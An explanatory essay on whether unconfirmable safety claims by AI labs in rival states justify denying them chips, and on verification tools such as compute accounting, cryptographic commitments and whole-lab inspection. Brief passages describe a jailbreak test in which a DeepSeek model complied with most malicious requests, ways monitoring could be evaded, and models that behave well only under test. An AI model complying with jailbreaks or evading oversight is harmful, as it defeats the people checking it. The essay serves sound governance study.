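# Unverifiable safety claims by AI labs in rival states, and the case for denying them compute

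## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, publish statements about how they test those models, what safeguards they add and how they guard against theft. Outsiders can check some of these statements but have to take others on trust. Some people in the United States are unwilling to trust Chinese developers in this way. They argue that because nobody outside can confirm what a Chinese developer says about its safety work, it matters which country's developers reach the frontier first, and the United States should keep advanced computer chips away from Chinese developers. Chinese writers make a similar complaint about American developers.

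A *rival-state lab* is an AI developer based in a country that the speaker's government treats as a strategic rival, so whether a company counts as one depends on the speaker's country. A *safety claim* is any statement by a developer about its tests, safeguards, security or the behaviour of its models. *Verification* means checking such a claim without relying on the developer's word.

A recent example of the problem came on October 24, 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and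 exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. It still scored higher than the company's previous model.

An official in Washington judging the danger of K3.1 Pro would have two numbers to go on, but Moonshot wrote the test, ran it and built the comparison model. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and test its trained parameters (the "weights"), but it had not released the weights on the day of the announcement. It promised them by November 4, and nobody outside the company could check the figures until then, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

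A government can measure what a rival's model does once it has access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' testing bodies, had examined the previous model that summer. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. It is harder for the official to check whether Moonshot filtered its data as described, what else it tested for and what it keeps in-house, and the evidence on those points is mostly the company's word.

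### Why chips can be withheld

In AI, *compute* means the specialised chips, and the processing done on them, that developers use to train and run models. Training a model means adjusting its parameters repeatedly until its output improves. K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but there are so many that a developer needs large numbers of chips designed for that arithmetic, working in parallel in a data centre. Running the finished model for users takes additional chips.

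Compute is probably the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to withhold. Research ideas can cross a border in a file or in somebody's head, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can design or make. The machines for making them also come from a handful of suppliers. A government with legal authority over these companies can require a licence for each sale and then refuse it. *Denying compute* covers withholding finished chips, withholding the tools for making them, and barring a customer from renting chips remotely in somebody else's data centre.

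In practice, denial is a matter of degree. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the American administration licensed sales to China of the H200, an older processor from the chip designer Nvidia, in May while trying to stop the more sophisticated B200 from entering through third countries. Two bills then before Congress proposed tighter controls. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would require location tracking on advanced chips and oblige exporters to report diversions. Senator Pete Ricketts's bill would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversarial nations, and would impose American controls on the allies' firms if those countries refused. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes lithography machines for printing circuits.

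The Ricketts bill is an *actor-based control*, a restriction based on the customer's identity, such as its country or owner. An *activity-based control* depends on what the customer does. An example would be a rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without first passing specified safety tests, which would apply equally to companies in California and Beijing.

To apply an actor-based control, an exporter has to know where the buyer is and who owns it. This may take some investigation, but it requires no knowledge of the buyer's safety practices. An activity-based control works only if somebody can find out what the lab did. If outsiders cannot check a lab in a rival state, they will also struggle to enforce an activity-based rule against it, which pushes people who start from the verification problem towards controls based on nationality. Those controls treat a careful Chinese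 lab and a reckless one the same way.

### Four premises and a separate claim about motive

Laid out in steps, the argument for denial runs as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot confirm what a rival-state lab says about its own safety work.
2. A safety claim that outsiders cannot confirm warrants a higher estimate of the risk from that lab.
3. This holds more strongly of rival-state labs than of labs at home.
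4. The higher estimate justifies denying the rival-state lab compute.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about what outsiders have the access and techniques to check, and it may be true of some safety claims and false of others. For example, anyone could download an open-weight model and measure how well it hacks, but they couldn't check a company's internal security arrangements this way.

Premise 2 depends on the difference between *actual risk*, the chance of harm given what a lab really does, and *perceived risk*, the chance an observer assigns on the evidence available. Not knowing whether Moonshot filtered its data changes only the risk the official perceives. "Higher" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an unconfirmed claim of good practice leaves an observer more worried than a confirmed one would, which is plainly true. It could also mean that the unconfirmed claim leaves the observer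 more worried than if the lab had said nothing, which is a much stronger assertion. People who use the argument seldom make clear which they mean.

Without premise 3, the argument doesn't apply to China in particular. If American labs' claims were just as hard to confirm, the argument would apply equally to them, and the natural remedy would be an activity-based rule for everyone. Premise 4 is a policy judgement. Someone could accept the earlier premises and still think that denying compute does too much harm, fails to keep chips out, or makes verification harder to get later.

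There is a further claim that often travels with these premises, although it is a claim of a different sort:

5. The lack of confirmation, and not the lab's actual practice, is what moves people to support denying compute.

Claim 5 is about supporters' psychology and politics, so it can be tested by looking at what supporters say, how they vote and what changes their minds. Whether denial is a good policy is a separate question, because a reason can justify a policy without motivating the people who back it. For example, a legislator might vote to ban imports of a contaminated food in order to protect local farmers. The contamination justifies the ban even if the legislator never considered it. Conversely, a voter may back the ban out of sincere fear of contamination when the food is clean, and then the fear explains the vote without justifying it. So premises 1 to 4 could all be sound while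 claim 5 is false, and claim 5 could be true of people whose reasoning is poor.

American politics in 2026 gives some reason to keep the two separate. In September Senate Democrats called for a harder line on chips during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said that President Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", as Roll Call reported, and accused him of negotiating away national security. Neither complaint concerns whether Chinese labs test their models, and both would still apply if a perfect inspection confirmed the labs' safety claims.

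In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal about his private life that partly involved an alleged Chinese spy. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that legislators and regulators would almost certainly tighten chip controls in response, even though the resignation did not logically affect the case for relaxing them. MacCarthy favours relaxation and was forecasting, so the piece is weak evidence of what legislators thought, but it does show how support for denial can rise in response to news that contains no information about any lab's safety work.

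### Who makes the argument

People who make this argument tend to state one or two of its premises and leave the rest unstated. The American developer Anthropic comes closer than most to linking safety to chip controls. In May 2026 it urged policymakers to tighten controls on compute for Chinese labs and added that a large American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

One of the clearest statements of the verification problem comes from Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published in August, Dong (2026) wrote that an open safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington "scant reassurance", however sincere it may be. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed such a pledge in December 2024. China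 Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treated it as a case of "imagined convergence", a warning to Western researchers who had begun to think that China and the West mean the same thing by AI safety. Dong's essay is good evidence that Chinese scholars recognise the objection, but because it describes Washington from Beijing, it is weaker evidence that American officials act on it.

Dong describes the same distrust in the other direction. From Beijing, an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models looks inseparable from those companies' interests. The essay's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first opened only to selected institutions, in April 2026. Dong complains that American institutions largely wrote the standards for judging such a model, that outsiders learn little about who carried out the assessment, and that access follows geopolitical camps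 more closely than safety records. Dong also argues that the vocabulary of AI safety now doubles as industrial policy and gives export controls "a respectable name". That amounts to a rival answer to claim 5, on which the safety reason is cover for a commercial one. Dong still calls the risks genuine. But when the same words describe a real danger and justify shutting out a competitor, an observer cannot easily tell which purpose they are serving.

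Dong accepts something like premise 1 but reaches a conclusion far from premise 4. Dong's model is Cold War arms control, in which the two sides built ways to check on each other without first trusting each other. Dong treats the lack of confirmation as a technical gap that scientists in both countries can narrow with tools such as replicable third-party tests and tamper-evident records. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint makes sense for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which need not rest on trust.

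ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, described the two governments growing more sceptical of each other's AI strategy while leaders in both countries said that safety depends on some cooperation. Washington accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Beijing accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in one essay both that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions, and that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

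That exchange is mostly about who wins and who is holding whom back, and very little of it concerns verification. It is much better evidence that distrust is mutual than that unconfirmed safety claims cause it.

Verification is a more established topic in discussion of the official talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue between May 2024 and May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* listed verification among the worries that could upset the new talks, alongside intent, access, security and relative advantage. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, set a modest goal for the talks, which was for each side to see enough of what the other fears, and what it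 is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless speed. Thorbecke also reported the fear in Beijing, voiced by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt at containment.

### Three complaints that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because "we can't trust Chinese labs" can mean at least three things.

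It can mean that the lab is careless in practice. The main concern is then *accident risk*, the risk that a developer loses control of a model or causes harm it did not intend, though poor safeguards against outside criminals also count. Evidence can test this charge. CAISI, an outside body, tried common jailbreaking techniques (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) on a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, and the model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, according to Anthropic's paper as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Someone who objects to DeepSeek on this ground is relying on a confirmed finding and doesn't need the argument from unverifiable claims.

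It can also mean that the lab might be careless and outsiders cannot tell. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. The article notes that the companies could have run tests privately. The missing disclosures therefore don't show whether the companies followed good safety practices or none at all. Premises 1 and 2 are about this complaint, which better disclosure or inspection could in principle resolve.

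It can also mean that the lab answers to a hostile state. The worry then is *misuse risk*, the risk that someone, including the developer's own government, uses a model to do harm on purpose. Amodei's description of China as an "autocratic country" suggests this meaning. Confirming the lab's safety claims does little to address this risk, since a reliable and well-controlled model may serve a hostile government better than an erratic one.

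Moonshot's announcement shows how the same evidence can affect the three charges differently. Suppose outside testers ran K3.1 Pro and confirmed that its hacking ability had dropped by as much as the company said. The charge of carelessness would look weaker, at least on cyber risk, and the charge that nobody can verify the company's claims would no longer apply to this one. But Moonshot must have had a version without the precautions, the one that scored 90.5 percent, to make its comparison, and an official worried about the Chinese state would now want to know who else can use it.

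## Which safety claims outsiders can check, and what inspection would add

An outsider can check K3.1 Pro's hacking score with only the model's weights and a good set of tests. To check what Moonshot removed from the training data, they would also need the company's training records, and probably some time with the staff who kept them.

So whether premise 1 holds depends on the claim and on how much access the outsider has. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly sorts methods for checking on a country into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected country's approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware. The table below applies this idea to six kinds of claim a lab might make.

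| Safety claim | What outsiders learn without the lab's consent | What documents add | What inspectors on site add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model behaves as described | A great deal if the weights are public, a sample of its behaviour if not | The developer's own results, for comparison | Whether the copy under test matches the one in use |
| A hosted service blocks harmful use | Which requests get through on the day of the test | The filters and account checks the company says it runs | Logs of what the filters caught and what staff did next |
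| The lab trained and tested a model as it says | Very little | A detailed account in the lab's own words | Training data, code, experiment logs and the people who did the work |
| The weights are secure against theft | Nothing, unless a breach comes to light | Policies and audit reports | Whether the defences exist and staff follow the rules |
| Models used only inside the lab are under control | The rough size of the lab's data centres | A list of the models and their uses | Which models are running, and on what tasks |
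| No secret training run exists | Clues from satellites, electricity use, chip sales and spies | An inventory of sites and chips | Whether declared sites match the inventory, but little about undeclared ones |

Safety claims about the behaviour of an open-weight model are the easiest for outsiders to check. Testers can run their own copy as often as they like, on questions the developer has never seen, and others can repeat the tests. If testers get the model to write working attack code, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, a more skilled team or someone who trains the model further might still succeed. Further training can also remove safeguards, so good behaviour in the published copy doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the copies other people use.

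Testers learn very little about the lab's process this way, because nobody can reliably work back from the weights to the documents the developer left out of the training data, the tests it ran before release, or the stronger model it withheld.

An outsider can test a hosted service, where the model stays on the developer's servers, by opening an account, sending harmful requests and counting how many get through. The result covers only the day of the test, because the company can later change the model or its filters without telling anyone. The tester also never sees internal measures, such as staff who review suspicious accounts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that a country evaluating another country's model must make sure it has the correct model, keep the process secure for both sides and have tests that work.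 The first is especially difficult with a hosted service, because the outsider sees only the model's answers.

Documents help most with claims about training and testing, because outsiders can look for specific faults in a detailed account. But they are still the lab's own account. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, noted that the European Union, the United States and China all have schemes for developers to document and report on their systems. It added that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight.

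Security claims are even harder to check, because an outsider cannot test a lab's defences without attacking them, and a clean record may mean either that the defences held or that nobody noticed the theft. Models that a lab keeps to itself are also hard to check from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that satellite images can show roughly how large a data centre is, and other sources may suggest what hardware is inside. Neither shows what the chips are computing, because the same chips can do many different jobs.

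"Inspectors on site" can also mean many things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels for outside assessment of AI companies, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The lower levels may be enough for an auditor whom a company invites in and who can assume that staff are mostly honest, but a government checking on a rival can't assume this.

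Premise 1 is therefore false for the behaviour of open-weight models, and only partly true for hosted ones. It is largely true of a lab's process, its security, its internal models and anything it says it is not doing. In those cases the obstacle is mostly lack of access, so outsiders might be able to confirm more if the lab and its government agreed to let them in.

### Claims the developer cannot confirm either

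Inspectors could not confirm some claims even with complete access. One example is a company's claim that its model is *aligned*, meaning that the model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, including in situations no test covered. The company itself has the weights, the logs and the staff, but it can only report how the model has behaved so far, and a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly elsewhere.

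Scher and Thiergart warned that the science of evaluation was at an early stage, so many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even if engineers solved the problems of security and of identifying the right model. They thought an ideal agreement might permit development only after international approval of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They used limits on the size of training runs as their example instead, because the field understood safety too poorly to discuss approval of safety cases in any detail.

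Inspectors could find out whether a lab had looked for signs of misalignment, how hard it had looked and whether it had published what it found, but they couldn't certify that the model is aligned. Current science doesn't allow that for any lab, so criticizing a Chinese lab for lacking such proof applies equally to labs in other countries.

### Turning a pledge into something checkable

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete claims that somebody can check. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published the paper in November. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary ways to check such claims. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable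 to both countries will need more research and testing. Other work on verification supplies tools of each kind.

*Oversight* relies on people. The two sides agree which sites, records and staff the inspectors may see, and the lab declares what it is doing. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the logs, the equipment and the staff's answers, and report any mismatch. Banking and nuclear power are already inspected this way. The method's reliability is limited by the inspectors' judgement and the honesty of the people they question.

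*Proof* relies on mathematics, and its attraction is that the lab can keep its secrets. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, points out that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while giving away nothing about a model's weights or data. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. As the lab trains or runs a model, its computers produce a *cryptographic commitment*. This is a short string computed from a file. Anyone who later sees the file can tell whether the string came from it, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.
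2. The lab gives the string to the other side and keeps the file.
3. When the time comes for a check, the lab sends the file, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
4. Computers there recompute the string. If it matches, this is the same file the lab committed to.
5. The computers run the agreed checks, which may include test questions that the inspecting country has kept secret, and release only the results.

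The shared data centre is still a proposal. A matching string shows that the lab hasn't changed the file, but doesn't show that it committed to the right file in the first place. Verification also requires evidence linking the string to the work the chips did.

Outsiders could check what programs a lab runs through its infrastructure, the chips and data centres themselves. Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which can keep data private during processing while letting an outsider confirm what program ran. Alternatively, engineers could add separate devices to the network connecting the chips to produce commitments for all the traffic. Either way, inspectors have to examine the hardware and then keep watching it, so that both countries know nobody has tampered with it.

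A worked example may help. Imagine a lab that pledges to "test our most powerful models for serious dangers before release". Nobody could ever catch the lab breaking this, because each phrase has some harmless reading. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a stricter rule: future frontier models must undergo specific tests of how much they would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and the developer must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. To get from the pledge to a claim that inspectors can check, negotiators would have to settle several things:

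- **Which models?** Every model whose training used more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations.
- **Which danger?** The help a model gives to someone seeking such weapons, as measured by a named set of tests.
- **What counts as passing?** A score below an agreed limit. A model above the limit needs fixing and another test.
- **By when?** Before the model becomes available to more than an agreed number of users.
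- **Which copy?** The commitment computed from the weights under test must match the one computed from the weights on the lab's servers.

The finished claim might read: "The model with this commitment scored below the limit on this test on March 1, and the public service has run no other model since." Each part is either true or false. The proof-based tools can establish the score and show that the tested and deployed copies match. Monitoring devices in the data centre can show what the servers are running. Inspectors would still need to ask staff whether the company has another service it didn't mention.

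*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds such devices, lists similar claims. One is that a given set of chips runs only a specific model that has passed certain tests. Others are that the chips run finished models and don't train new ones, and that a training run uses agreed code and data.

Making the pledge precise enough to check narrows it from serious dangers in general to one danger and one set of tests. Baker and colleagues say that confirming a score or a training size does not establish whether the rule addresses the policy concern, which has to be worked out separately. A lab could meet every condition above and still release a model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

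### The tools and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. They intend the layers to be largely independent, so that a fully built version of any one could verify compliance alone and several together would cover each other's failures. Their assessment looks like this:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features already common, but with unsolved technical problems | Insecure chips may need replacing, and each side must trust the chips' suppliers |
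| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | Some versions would fit existing chips, but technical and security problems remain | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Would fit existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems | Someone has to make and install the sensors, and probably build the trusted cluster |
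| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations through a confidential channel | Ready to implement | Depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Relatively simple, with precedents | Depends on whether people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information from human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | Has precedents, and a country may be able to act alone | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

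A determined state may try to evade any of these methods. Baker and colleagues designed their framework to account for evasion, and they outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that the chip features, taps and sensors could be circumvented until much more research is done and teams have tried hard to break them. The methods that rely on people could give some assurance sooner.

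Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors with access could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, but that most of the technical methods needed years of research. One device they considered promising, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, might take less than two years to design and test. Harack and colleagues suggest that equipment outside the chip might need as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips might take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply. But they also say nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to deploy the network devices on a large scale, so "several months" is best read as the optimistic end of the range.

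Overall, they judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate agreements to pool resources for a shared project as already verifiable. They rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as hard to verify both now and after those five years, largely because militaries will not want anyone examining the devices.

All of these estimates assume that somebody does the work, and by the summer of 2026 some of it had started. Amodo was building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which would repeat part of a declared job and check that the answers agree. The same post describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which seems like the right way to earn the trust of a suspicious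 government. Still, one rack is much smaller than a national system. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of recent work from December 1 by a self-described non-expert, concluded that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

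Researchers disagree about how much employees can help verify safety claims. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that these can cover almost any claim, including claims about development practices that no sensor would detect. Harack and colleagues think such methods have severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a state could keep inspectors away from the people who saw a violation, or give the sensitive work only to people it trusts. Both can be right about different cases. An ordinary employee might well report that a company skipped its safety tests to meet a launch date. A secret state project would employ fewer people, chosen for their loyalty, and they would face far more danger if they reported it to a foreign government. So employees are probably a better source on carelessness than on deliberate concealment by a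 state.

### Showing that something does not exist

A suspicious government often cares most about a negative claim, such as that the lab has no secret training run. According to Harack and colleagues, a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but a state that wants to prove it lacks the capability, or that no hidden team is working on it, has to supply a lot of evidence of different kinds and may still fail to convince.

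They describe three ways in which inspectors cope. The first is to start with declarations, because a list of sites and chips makes specific claims that inspectors can check against what they find on site. The second is to look for omissions using sources that don't depend on the list, such as satellites and intelligence. The third is to count something in limited supply, most obviously chips in the case of AI.

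An article in War on the Rocks describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Both would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on certain chips, and any run above that amount that wasn't declared and monitored would be prohibited. This would replace a vague promise of "no surprises" with a numerical threshold that could be compared with the computation a run used.

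To take illustrative numbers, suppose a country has 100,000 of these chips. Over a 30-day month they can supply 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm that declared jobs and idle time account for 70 million, at most 2 million are unexplained. If a run above the threshold needs 10 million, none can have taken place on those chips that month. Scher and Thiergart call this method *compute accounting*, and it lets inspectors rule out a secret run without having to look for one.

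The margin has to be small, though, because it adds up. Five months like this one leave 10 million chip-hours unexplained, which is enough for the prohibited run. If better training methods let researchers get the same model from 2 million chip-hours, a single month's remainder is enough. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues for this reason that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute. Inspectors would find research on algorithms much harder to track than chips.

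The sum also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. The concentration of the industry helps here. Harack and colleagues note that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, dominates their production. But secret production would make the count misleading, and Harack and colleagues accept that inspectors could only estimate how many chips they might be missing. Inspection would therefore limit the size of anything hidden. That might be enough to rule out a very large training run, but it would do little to rule out a small team doing dangerous work with modest resources.

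### Inspectors inside the lab

The most direct proposal would need little of this equipment. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers from August 2026, calls for *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. The commentary compares this access to that of a company's head of information security, but without the power to operate anything.

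The inspectors would be like embedded evaluators, outside assessors who get ongoing, employee-like access to a lab, but they would answer to a rival government. According to the commentary, many of the records they would need already exist, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could question staff and use AI agents to search these records for possible violations.

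The proposal is meant to enforce a slowdown, for example by restricting AI systems that do AI research on their own, but the same access would also settle many ordinary safety claims. An inspector at Moonshot could read the code that filtered the training data, compare the data before and after filtering, and ask the engineers what they removed. The inspector could also find the version of K3.1 Pro without the precautions and see who had been using it. None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet.

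It is less certain how well inspection would work against a state that meant to cheat. The commentary says inspectors would make it extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed, but it supports this with comparisons to air-traffic control and nuclear plants, not a trial. It also suggests that inspectors could use the company's own AI agents to read the records, which would mean relying on a tool supplied by the company under inspection. For projects outside the inspected labs, it relies on chip accounting, using satellite images, electricity use, and the big chip producers' production and sales records.

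The commentary's main precedent is the Cold War. It says Russian and American inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads for more than two decades. This is a strong reply to the claim that rivals will never accept inspections, but reaching that point took a long time. Harack and colleagues note that every nuclear arms control agreement before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on what each side could observe for itself.

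*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two nuclear precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, mainly by looking for missing material. Arms control verification takes place between states that have agreed to limit themselves, and its methods range from the very intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty to remote sensors that detect nuclear tests. Panda, who comes from the nuclear field, thinks AI writers don't distinguish the two carefully enough. Counting chips resembles the agency's work with nuclear material, but putting rival inspectors inside a lab is much closer to the INF Treaty and needs the same kind of political agreement. Panda thinks politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main one for AI.

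AI is harder to inspect than missiles in one respect, because a banned training run may use the same chips, in the same building, as a permitted one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of three types of nuclear agreement, nonetheless concluded that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems for AI to a level that was managed successfully in nuclear arms control. These preparations include secure and affordable ways to check hardware once inspectors have access to it, and an early, incomplete inspection system, so that governments can close the gaps quickly if they decide to.

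Demanding certainty about a Chinese lab would set a higher standard than the United States set for the Soviet Union in nuclear arms control. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, then US secretary of state, telling Congress about the INF Treaty in 1988: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." Shultz argued that successive layers of procedure made the treaty's checks effective enough.

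### What the host gives away

The usual objection to whole-lab inspection is that no country would let a rival see so much. Political scientists call the general problem the *transparency-security trade-off*, a concept Harack and colleagues take from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word, but what they see may also show them how to harm it. An inspector who visits a base to count missiles also learns where the base is, how its guards work and what its weak points are. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they reach no agreement, even when both would prefer one.

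According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the problem depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspectors learn beyond what they came to check, and how much the rival already knows. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks would also have exposed trade secrets across the civilian biotechnology industry. A method that showed only whether a state was complying might involve no trade-off.

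Inspectors could start now, but the methods that are ready expose a great deal about a lab. Much research therefore goes into commitments and shared data centres, which would expose little but are not ready. Exposure is the most serious problem for claims about security. To confirm that a lab has protected its weights, an inspector needs to know how the protection works, and the inspector's government may be the one the lab fears will steal the weights.

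A commentary in AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are leaking anyway. Staff move between companies and publish research, and states can recruit insiders or break into networks, so inspectors would add little to what a rival could already get. The argument is sound in form, and Harack and colleagues agree that the trade-off disappears if a rival's intelligence agencies have already learned everything an inspection would expose. But that condition is hard to meet, because a rival may have stolen some research without having the current weights or a full record of every experiment. The commentary also lists insiders among the main ways that secrets escape, and whole-lab inspection would create a new group of insiders who work for the other side. Its case is stronger for research ideas, which do spread, than for weights, which a lab could protect by letting inspectors run tests without copying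 anything.

The trade-off also makes it hard to know what to conclude when a state refuses inspection. In nuclear non-proliferation, Baker and colleagues note, other countries can presume that a state which won't cooperate is probably in violation. That works when the state has already accepted the rules, but no agreement requires Chinese or American labs to admit a rival's inspectors. A state may also refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would learn about the security apparatus protecting his regime and that foreign powers would use the information to attack it. Similarly, a lab may have reason to keep inspectors out because its safety practices are poor or because it is careful and has valuable weights to protect.

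## How far an unconfirmed claim should raise an estimate of risk

An official who can't inspect a lab in a rival state still has to estimate the risk it poses. Premise 2 of the argument for denying it compute is that this estimate should be higher when nobody can confirm the lab's safety claims.

To test the premise with invented numbers, suppose the official thinks the lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful lab has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year, and a careless lab has a 5 percent chance. The official's estimate is the average, 3 percent. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the lab is careful, the estimate in percent is 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*).

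Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating *p*. Suppose a careful lab would produce a certain piece of news with probability *a*, and a careless lab would produce it with probability *b*. Once the news arrives, the chance that the lab is careful becomes:

*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, *p* does not change. News should change the official's estimate only if one kind of lab is more likely to produce it than the other.

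If inspectors could confirm or refute the claim, the official's estimate would move from 3 percent to either 1 percent or 5 percent, with equal chances of each. A lab with an unconfirmed claim therefore looks more dangerous than one that has passed inspection but less dangerous than one that has failed. The 3 percent estimate already allows for both results.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

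Suppose the lab announces that it tests its models thoroughly. A careful lab would say this, and so would a careless one, because the claim takes no effort to make and nobody can check it. Both *a* and *b* are 1, so the estimate stays at 3 percent.

Economists call this kind of statement *cheap talk*. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender privately knows a value on a scale and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range that contains the value. For example, a lab that knows its safety is 63 out of 100 might credibly convey only that it is in the upper half, because the receiver knows the lab would like to look a little safer than it is.

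How much a receiver can learn from an unverified claim depends on how closely its interests match the sender's. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* show that the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but that its messages carry no information if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. American and Chinese interests in AI safety fall in between, since each side wants an advantage and neither wants an accident that kills people in both countries. A lab's private warning that its own model had done something alarming would therefore deserve more belief than a public assurance that all is well, because fewer labs would have a reason to invent the warning.

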